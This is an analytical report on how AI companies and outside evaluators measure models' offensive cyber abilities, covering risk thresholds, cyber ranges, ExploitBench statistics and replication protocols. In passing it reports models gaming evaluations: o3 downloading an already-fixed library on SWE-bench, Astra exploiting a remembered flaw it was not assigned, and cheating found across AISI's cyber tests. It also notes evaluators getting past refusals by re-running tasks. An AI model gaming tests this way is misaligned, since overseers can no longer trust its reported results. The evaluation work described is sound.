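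Evaluators can also adjust a score for refusals. On a 60-question biology test, OpenAI gives Astra 63.3% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, which means Astra gave 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests OpenAI's models, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra refused everything on RemoteExploitBench, so its score there would be 0% under the first method and 100% under the second, and the third would produce no score. OpenAI doesn't publish adjusted scores for Astra's cyber capability tests.

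### What the risk levels mean

Providers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected its members' definitions of these levels. Many mention a zero-day, which is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from the model. The last column is a judgement based on the published evidence on Astra, apart from OpenAI's own rating.

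| Provider | Level | Definition | Would Astra reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Yes |
| OpenAI | Critical | Develops zero-day exploits "in many hardened real world critical systems without human intervention", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Yes, according to OpenAI |
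| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | Probably |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Unclear |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically takes over a well-protected corporate network | Unclear |
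| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Possibly |
| Microsoft | Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or enables experts to carry out new attacks on hardened targets | Probably |
| Amazon | One level | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Probably |

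Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its definition depends on expected harm, so exploit tests can't show whether a model has reached a level without an estimate of who would use the model and what damage they would do. Meta's Cyber 1 requires taking over a whole network, which a browser exploit doesn't demonstrate. Astra came closer to Cyber 2 when it broke into the official release of a browser, but one success doesn't show that it can do so reliably. Meta's Cyber 3 covers large-scale fraud, which none of these hacking tests measures.

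Anthropic's entry is a single description without graded levels. The company's limits on access to Mythos Preview and on Opus 5's offensive cybersecurity training show more about how it treats the risk than the entry does.

A "Critical" rating can also mean different things at different companies. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, not Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The researchers' involvement counts against a Critical rating under OpenAI's zero-day condition, which requires the model to work without human intervention. Microsoft's definition of Critical covers help to experts, so the same result could support a Critical rating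 at Microsoft.

Even OpenAI's own rating required judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 3 September, the company had said that Astra met that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" with the right tools and access.

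Irregular's results support this only in part. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts did see Astra exploit a released browser and a hardened operating system. The two evaluations may have used different targets and budgets, and OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened". Exploiting two systems in OpenAI's laboratory is strong evidence of ability, but it is debatable whether two systems count as "many".

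### The 2025 critique

In 2025, critics argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their claims that models were safe. OpenAI said its models couldn't do well enough on professional CTFs to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say what score would change its conclusion. Google's scores were reassuringly low, but it didn't give a threshold either. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than its predecessor on three cyber ranges but didn't give the results.

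The critics also objected to weak elicitation. A low score from a weak set-up can't show that a model lacks an ability. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

OpenAI's Astra card answers some of these objections. The company states the two conditions for a Critical rating, describes attacks on real software and includes results from an outside company. It also retired its old CTF set and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. It warns that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated because, on one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and reports that Astra still did much better than Sol.

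The conclusion is also easier to support than those of 2025. OpenAI says its tests give a lower bound on ability, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it remains below one. The critique therefore applies less to Astra's Critical rating than to GPT-5.6-Cyber's High rating, which implies that the model lacks the abilities that define Critical.

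OpenAI still doesn't specify what cyber score would trigger a rating, although it gives indicative thresholds for its biology tests. A company that decides after seeing the results can weigh the same evidence differently for a model it wants to release, although one defence of this approach is that a fixed score would soon become outdated, as the CTF set did. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to interpret terms such as "significant" uplift, which makes ratings hard to compare between companies.

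### Testers who work with the provider

Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment of Astra and published its own account, which gives readers a second description of the tests. OpenAI reported in its card that Astra failed to break fully hardened targets, even though this complicates the rating. Irregular is still reporting the flaws it found to the affected companies, so readers can't yet learn which cloud database let an attacker without an account change its data.

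Much less is public about the jailbreak tests. OpenAI doesn't name the four companies or publish separate reports from them. It asks them to submit their successful attacks so that it can fix the weaknesses. It says long relationships help the companies learn its policies and improve their methods, but a company that hopes for more work from OpenAI also has a reason not to embarrass it. There is no sign that this affected the Astra results, but outsiders can see only OpenAI's summary. The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty similarly limits what outsiders can learn.

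### Why providers leave out details

Providers have good reasons for some of these gaps. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, so naming the software could help attackers before a fix exists. OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards because some of the details could help people get around them. Secrecy can also protect the tests. SRE-Bench uses privately developed programs to avoid contamination, a real concern after Astra used a remembered flaw on ExploitBench.

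These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The need to hide a product's name mostly ends once its users have installed a patch. Test questions may have to stay private for as long as the test is in use, but a provider can still publish how many there are and how they are scored. None of the three reasons explains why a provider would leave out the checkpoint, the token budget, the testers' hours or whether refusals were switched off. Publishing those details would hardly help an attacker, and readers need them to compare one provider's results with another's.

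## Tests of several providers' models by one evaluator

When one evaluator tests two providers' models, it can use the same tasks, budget and scoring rule for each, so any difference in the results is much more likely to come from the models. Readers also don't need to reconstruct each provider's settings. Government institutes and security companies published several such comparisons in 2026. Some showed clear differences between the models, but others had too few runs to tell them apart.

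### AISI's simulated corporate network

AISI compares models from different providers on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. The range is easier than most real networks because nobody defends it, the agent isn't penalized for triggering alerts, and the designers built in a route to the goal.

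The first two rows below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), and the next two from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The rest come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Runs that completed the attack | Average steps out of 32 |
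|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| Leading US models in July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on this range in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

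The ranking applies only to a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. The older models' averages are also less precise, because Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

### What ten runs can show

The later Mythos Preview completed six of its ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed three, but ten runs each are too few to establish that Mythos Preview is better. This follows from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, which starts by assuming that the two models are equally good. Under that assumption, their nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs.

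Mythos Preview succeeded in six of its ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of its ten. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With GPT-5.5 at three successes, Mythos Preview would have needed nine for the difference to be significant.

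This doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a lead of about 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to a lead of about 60 for Mythos Preview. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 50 runs at that price would cost about $4,250.

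The average number of steps makes better use of a small sample. A run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 5 both count as failures, but they affect the average differently. But steps aren't equally hard, so a model can gain several by getting past a single obstacle.

GPT-5.5's narrow lead over Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks (71.4% to 68.6%) may also rest on few attempts. Digital Watch also reports scores of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four scores are consistent with 105 attempts per model, perhaps five at each of 21 tasks. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on its expert tasks, so the model's score changed by more than the gap between the two models, perhaps because AISI reran the tests or changed the tasks.

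A few runs are enough to tell two models apart when the difference between them is extreme. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value for its comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 0.002.

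Both Astra models scored 100% in Zero Energy, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. GPT-6.2 Astra was more efficient, with a median cost of $168 per successful run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. All three models come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't compare providers.

### Two checkpoints under one name

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, partly because AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The version in AISI's April report completed The Last Ones three times but never completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, that model completed The Last Ones twice and scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

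On that evidence, the models were about equal. Schneier (2026) wrote on 13 May, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos. The title went further than the tests, because AISI's tasks require a model to both find and exploit weaknesses, so the scores don't measure discovery separately.

A day later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten in AISI's tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners had this newer version, so anyone who had read only the April report would have compared GPT-5.5 with a model those partners weren't using.

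The range results alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones gives the same p-value of 0.37 as before. Combining the two ranges lowers it to about 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual threshold. GPT-5.5 had the same results as the earlier checkpoint, with three completions of The Last Ones and none of Cooling Tower, so comparing it with the newer checkpoint also gives a combined p-value of about 0.07.

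Epoch AI also used other benchmarks to support its view that the April checkpoint was much stronger. It lists "Mythos Preview (Early)" and "Mythos Preview (April)" as separate models. The distinction matters for tests such as Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which a model writes rules for detecting attacks, because the published Mythos score is for the early version.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench separated GPT-5.5 and Mythos much more clearly. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, launched it in May 2026 with specialists from Carnegie Mellon University and experienced Chrome researchers. It divides the path to full control of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 steps grouped in five tiers. Early steps include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later ones include reading and writing memory at will, and the highest tier is running arbitrary code.

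According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Mythos averaged 9.90 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Even if Mythos fell short of that tier on both of GPT-5.5's flaws, two equally capable models would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Because the models' results differed on so many flaws, ExploitBench's 41 are enough to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

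Mythos received occasional human hints, or "nudges", during the run. Hints can help a model that has the necessary skill but gives up early or pursues the wrong idea, so a nudged score doesn't measure fully autonomous ability. Infosecurity Magazine mentions nudges only for Mythos. If GPT-5.5 had none, the nudges may explain part of the gap, but their effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

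UK AISI and CAISI jointly ran ExploitBench and found that the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This is close to Mythos's 21 and gives that figure some support from different evaluators, though it isn't a repeat of the same run.

David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, warned against generalising from the result. He said a model might not do as well against a web application as against Chrome, a sophisticated program that people have audited for years. A model that is good at corrupting memory in V8 may be only average at guessing passwords or moving through a corporate network.

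Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. It released ExploitBench alongside training environments intended to improve models' exploitation skills. A model trained in those environments could improve more on ExploitBench than on other hacking tasks.

The benchmark separated the leading models for only about four months. Goryachev (2026) reports that the model before GPT-6 Astra scored 78.5%, and Astra reached 100% in September. Both figures come from OpenAI, so they don't belong in the same ranking as Bugcrowd's results.

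### American and Chinese models

CAISI has published several comparisons of American and Chinese models that include cyber tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20, a gap too large to attribute to small samples.

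The average ExploitBench scores were 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 also got further on The Last Ones, so all three groups rank in the same order on both tests. Because the tests measure quite different skills, this is more convincing than the same order on a second benchmark of browser exploits would have been.

The number of complete solutions on The Last Ones is weaker evidence by itself. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which differs significantly from seven in ten (p ≈ 0.02) but not quite from six in ten (p ≈ 0.06).

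AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones. It reports results on a larger set of 70 tasks in four levels of difficulty. Every model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

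AISI checked whether these matches depended on the low token limit by repeating the comparison with 50 million tokens per attempt on all 96 of its tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that the matches didn't depend on the limit, given how much a larger budget can change a ranking.

On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them. A model may stall on a range because it can't carry out the next attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the number of steps it completes doesn't show which. A buyer who wants help with short, well-defined security tasks might therefore find GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders than its range result suggests.

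### Irregular's tests

Scores that providers publish separately can also be comparable if an outside company designed the test and confirms the figures, as Irregular did for CyScenarioBench. Without that confirmation, readers could not have told from the system cards whether the conditions matched.

On CyScenarioBench, an outside test of long attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, below the 36.7% that Claude Mythos 5 had scored. Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, another such test.

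Chance could explain the disagreement. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench had ten scenarios, so solving one more every time would raise a model's score by ten points, about the gap between Sol and Mythos 5. The models may also have different strengths, or Irregular may have changed the test after June. It is unclear from this evidence whether Sol or Mythos 5 is better at long attacks.

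Irregular also built FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and devices, including phones, routers and databases. Searches of real software are usually hard to compare because each one has a different target, starting point and goal. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes how the company fixes these conditions:

1. The environment is a particular version and set-up of a real system, usually with its normal defences.
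2. The objective is a security failure that the model must cause, such as reading a user's contacts.
3. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

Irregular lets each model choose its own route to the objective. It hides a flag that becomes visible only if the model succeeds, and resets the system so that each model starts from the same position. It also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to list the installed apps. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

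Because nobody plants the flaws, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. Its results for two OpenAI models suggest that the predictions are only rough:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so a result like "solves 39% of Hard challenges" is weak evidence of a model's absolute level. The comparison between the models is more reliable, since both faced the same challenges and Astra did much better in each of the first three groups.

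Real systems also change, and once a company publishes a flaw, a later model may find it by recalling or looking up the report. Irregular therefore accepts a comparison only if the models are tested on the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time, which rules out comparing a June run with a September run even on the same snapshot. Irregular used the same snapshot for Sol and Astra but doesn't give the dates of the runs, so readers can't tell whether the comparison meets the timing requirement.

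Irregular has also tested other developers' models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes running GLM-5.2 on the same three suites that Irregular used for Sol and Astra. Irregular ran the model on its own machines, so the developer had no control over access and there is no doubt about which version was tested. A closed model can't be tested this way unless the provider hands over a copy.

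### One scale from many tests

Evaluators can also combine several benchmarks, even if no model has taken them all. CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. On CAISI's cyber scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For a model with ability a and a task with difficulty d, this corresponds to:

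probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One that is 400 points stronger succeeds 91% of the time.

Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third model tested on both. Suppose two invented providers, Alder and Birch, each test their own model on a different benchmark, and both models score 50%. A third model scores 80% on Alder's benchmark and 30% on Birch's. If all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard, the third model is about 241 Elo points stronger than Alder's model and 147 points weaker than Birch's. Birch's model is therefore about 388 points stronger than Alder's and should score about 90% on Alder's benchmark.

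The estimate depends on how well each evaluator elicited the third model's abilities. If a better harness had raised the third model's score on Birch's benchmark from 30% to 50%, while the score of Birch's model stayed the same, the two models would appear equal. The prediction for Birch's model on Alder's test would then fall from 90% to 80%.

Epoch AI's cyber index also links models through benchmarks they have in common, but Epoch AI collects most of its scores from other organisations' publications. It assumes that:

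- one number can describe a model's cyber ability
- scores from different evaluators are close enough to comparable
- it has estimated each benchmark's attainable maximum correctly

The assumption about maximum scores probably matters little for ExploitGym, because Epoch AI found that its results hardly changed for any ceiling of 50% or more. The assumption of a single ability is more doubtful. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development and only one focuses on defence, so a model that was excellent at finding or repairing flaws could still rank low.

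Epoch AI calculated each model's lead in months by comparing its score with the straight-line trend in Epoch AI's index since early 2025. Mythos Preview led by about 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13), meaning it scored as high as the trend predicted for a model released about 7 months later. GPT-5.5 led by about 3 months (1 to 5).

The models may differ even though these intervals overlap. Both intervals include uncertainty about the trend, which affects the two models similarly. If the true trend line were higher, both leads would shrink, but the gap between the models might barely change. An interval for the gap itself would better show whether the models differ.

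Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes largely from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is weaker evidence because Anthropic created the test and supplied the result. Epoch AI took the 100% score on it from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. ExploitBench and AISI's ranges also favour Mythos Preview and don't have this problem, so the conclusion that it leads doesn't depend on Anthropic's own test.

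CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a similar weakness because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The evaluators could run only a few tests because of limits on how they could host the model. CAISI gives the score a wider confidence interval for that reason, but the interval can't show how Kimi K3 would have done on skills that ExploitBench doesn't cover.

### What one evaluator can't equalise

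A common harness may still suit some models better than others. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Scores from a common harness may also be less relevant to a buyer who plans to use the provider's own tools.

The same token budget can also cost very different amounts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs wouldn't help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same point, but if each run had a 1% chance of completing the attack, 71 runs would give a 51% chance of at least one success.

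The same token limit can also hold back some models more than others. AISI compared models over time on its shorter tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it were too high to measure differences. It knew that recent models benefit most from higher limits. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

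Safeguards also affect the results. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models before comparing them with Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. This was fairer than comparing the public versions, but a model's training may still lead it to refuse or hold back. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating the tasks a few times.

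Evaluators also depend on providers for access to closed models. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If OpenAI changed the model before releasing it, the result may not apply to the version customers received. Results can differ between versions of a model, as Mythos Preview's did between checkpoints.

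The test environment may have faults that affect every model. In Zero Energy, a router error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The models still had no passwords, and AISI plans to correct the error in the next version. If Sol had the same advantage, the comparison with the Astra models is still fair, but the result overstates how well the Astra models would do from outside the network. Testing models under the same conditions also doesn't prevent cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

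None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Cyber, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym is still based on OpenAI's own runs. An outside test might not confirm that order, because in OpenAI's earlier ExploitBench runs the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

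## What independent replication would require

Independent replication means that people who don't answer to a provider repeat its test, with enough information and access to confirm or refute the result. For example, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym. Outsiders could check this by re-scoring the logs of OpenAI's runs, running the test again, or trying both models on new tasks, and each method would catch different mistakes.

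### Re-scoring, re-running and new tasks

Re-scoring means taking the provider's records and judging again which attempts succeeded. It requires very little computing and no access to the model. It can show that some counted successes weren't genuine. CAISI re-scored its own logs from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair software. It had given the agents internet access to install packages, and OpenAI's o3 used it to download a newer version of the library that already contained the repair. The automatic scorer accepted the result, and only the transcript showed where it came from. But re-scoring can't reveal runs that the provider left out of the logs, or show that a better harness would have raised the score.

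Re-running the test on the same model, with the same tasks and settings, can show that the reported success rate was wrong, for example if the provider's ten runs were lucky. But it will usually reproduce any fault in the tasks. If the model could read a flag from a file without solving the task, it will probably do so again.

New tasks test the broader claim that readers usually care about, such as that one model writes exploits better than another. A different result on new tasks doesn't make the original figure false, because the model may be strong on one kind of software and weak on another. Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued on the blog Schneier on Security that language models do best on software like that in their training data, including major browsers and the Linux kernel. A provider could therefore report an accurate result for Linux that doesn't hold for medical devices or industrial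 controllers.

Results from searches for unknown flaws are the hardest to repeat, partly because they depend on timing and luck, as Irregular points out. A fair repeat has to use the same version of the software and take place before the findings are published.

### A protocol for a repeatable test

A provider and an outside tester would need to settle nine things:

1. A named checkpoint that stays available. Mythos Preview's two checkpoints gave different results under one name, and nobody can repeat a test on a version that the provider has withdrawn.
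2. Access with safeguards both on and off, to separate the model's skill from what a customer or misuser would get.
3. The harness and prompts, which probably explain why Vidoc and Semgrep got opposite results from the same models.
4. Results across a range of budgets. This need not cost much, because the log of a run of 50 million tokens also shows whether the model had succeeded by 2 million. The shortcut works only if the model doesn't pace itself to a limit it knows about.
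5. All attempts, not the best ones. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a provider that runs five batches of ten attempts and publishes the best batch will report 47% on average.
6. Full transcripts. Without them, nobody can re-score the test or notice that a model looked up the answer.
7. Fresh tasks that neither the provider nor the public has seen. A new benchmark isn't enough if the agent can find the solutions online during the test.
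8. A scoring rule fixed before the runs. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's total is 75% higher if every flag counts than if the attack must use the specified flaw, so an evaluator who sees the results before choosing a rule can favour a model.
9. Agreed stages and severity rules for vulnerability counts. Otherwise, one provider may count suspicions and another patches.

The severity rule has to name the person or model that gives the rating, because the count of critical flaws can depend on the rater. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of 1,868 findings with those of the outside security firms, and 88% matched exactly. But Claude rated 302 findings as critical and the firms only 189, so using Claude's ratings would make the count of critical flaws 60% higher. Anthropic explains that the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

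The protocol should also require reviewing a random sample of candidate findings. Schneier and Lie complained in April 2026 that Anthropic hadn't published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. Anthropic has since published a 94.2% confirmation rate, but only for findings it had selected for review. Reviewing a random 400 of its 37,966 candidates would show what share were real to within about five percentage points. The firms had already completed about 16 times that many reviews by November.

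### How many runs a comparison needs

AISI's ten runs per model were too few to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 30%. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at 80%. For rates of 30% and 60%, the calculation is:

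n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 39.2

So the comparison takes about 40 runs per model. The earlier figure was nearly 50 because Fisher's exact test is more conservative with small samples.

Smaller gaps need far more runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 runs per model. Detecting the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks would take about 4,200. The true number could be lower, since the formula treats every attempt as equally uncertain, and some tasks are so easy or hard that a model nearly always gets the same result.

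Extra runs also reduce only the uncertainty that comes from random variation between runs. With forty runs on a single cyber range, an evaluator can tell which model is better on that range, but needs more ranges to tell whether that range is typical.

### What the runs would cost

The costs below are published prices multiplied by 40. AISI's estimates for The Last Ones assume full use of a 100-million-token budget. The Zero Energy totals are rougher because the published prices are medians for successful runs, and a failing model could cost more.

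| Model | Test | Cost per run | Cost of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | $1.19 | $48 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | $46 | $1,840 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | $85 | $3,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 | $6,720 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 | $17,160 |

Testing two models at Opus 4.6's price, with safeguards both on and off, would take 160 runs and cost $13,600, which a university department could afford. Determining whether the gap of under three points on AISI's expert tasks is real would take 4,200 attempts on each of two models. That would cost $84,000 at $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's experiment with large token budgets.

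Reading the transcripts may cost more than producing them. If each of the 160 runs took three hours to review, the job would take 480 hours. Evaluators increasingly hand this work to AI, with mixed results. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the logs, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". CAISI's mix of automatic screening and human checks is a reasonable compromise, though it can still miss cheating.

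### The protocol applied to the 948 Linux exploits

OpenAI's claim that one run produced exploits for 948 Linux flaws is a good test of the protocol, because OpenAI has disclosed more about this claim than providers usually do about a vulnerability total.

| Item | What is public | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An "upcoming cyber model", later released as GPT-6 Cyber | No, the exact version is unknown |
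| Access | Vetted security teams can use GPT-6 Cyber | Partly |
| Harness and prompts | The stages of the pipeline and general guidance on writing patches | Partly, by building a similar pipeline |
| Range of budgets | The total cost of one run | No |
| All attempts | Totals at each stage, and some errors in an early run | No, the findings behind the totals aren't public |
| Transcripts | No release reported | No |
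| Fresh tasks | The latest kernel in mid-October 2026 | Only for a time, as flaws become public |
| Scoring rule | Root access on a standard desktop system, through the assigned flaw | Partly |
| Stages and severity | Stages with totals; OpenAI's researchers review severity | Partly, through patches and maintainers' ratings |

Patches offer the most direct check. Help Net Security reported that by the end of OpenAI's analysis, the official kernel had fixed 61 of the flaws and patches for another 43 were in preparation. An outsider who knew which fixes belonged to the run could study them, install the older kernel and try to exploit the flaws. Success would show that the flaws were real and dangerous, but not that OpenAI's model had exploited them without human help.

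OpenAI reports that a sample of 166 exploits used ten techniques that neither its researchers nor outside kernel experts had seen before. It withheld the details for safety reasons and did not name the experts, so readers have to trust its summary. It is also unclear which model used the techniques. According to ENTER.CO, OpenAI's July run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits, so the sample may have come from that run rather than the October one, though the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

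An outside team could audit the claim without using the model. If OpenAI let the team pick 100 of the 948 exploits at random and all 100 worked through the stated flaw, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 26 of the 948 were faulty. In the early run in which 20 of 200 successful exploits used the wrong flaw, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included several of those 20.

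Repeating the search would cost more, but an evaluator could test a sample of the targets. The run covered 5,034 targets at an average cost of about $241 each, so a random tenth would cost roughly $121,000 and, if OpenAI's result is typical, yield about 95 exploited flaws. If the flaws are spread fairly evenly, chance alone would usually keep the total between about 75 and 115. A total of 40 would be strong evidence against the claim, while 85 would support it. The evaluator would need the same kernel version and the same checkpoint, and would have to search before information about the flaws became available to the model.

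OpenAI's smaller test on a hardened kernel would be cheaper to check. It used an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on Linux. The pipeline produced 21 exploits that gained extra rights, for $32,936 in API credits. OpenAI estimated that these would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them. Google had confirmed 26 comparable exploits from all entrants so far that year, so the claim would have strong outside support if Google accepted even half of OpenAI's. Some might fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, such as OpenAI's changes to the target.

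### Sealed findings for unpatched flaws

While providers hold back the details of unpatched flaws, readers can't see the evidence. Anthropic's partial answer is a ledger of hash commitments.

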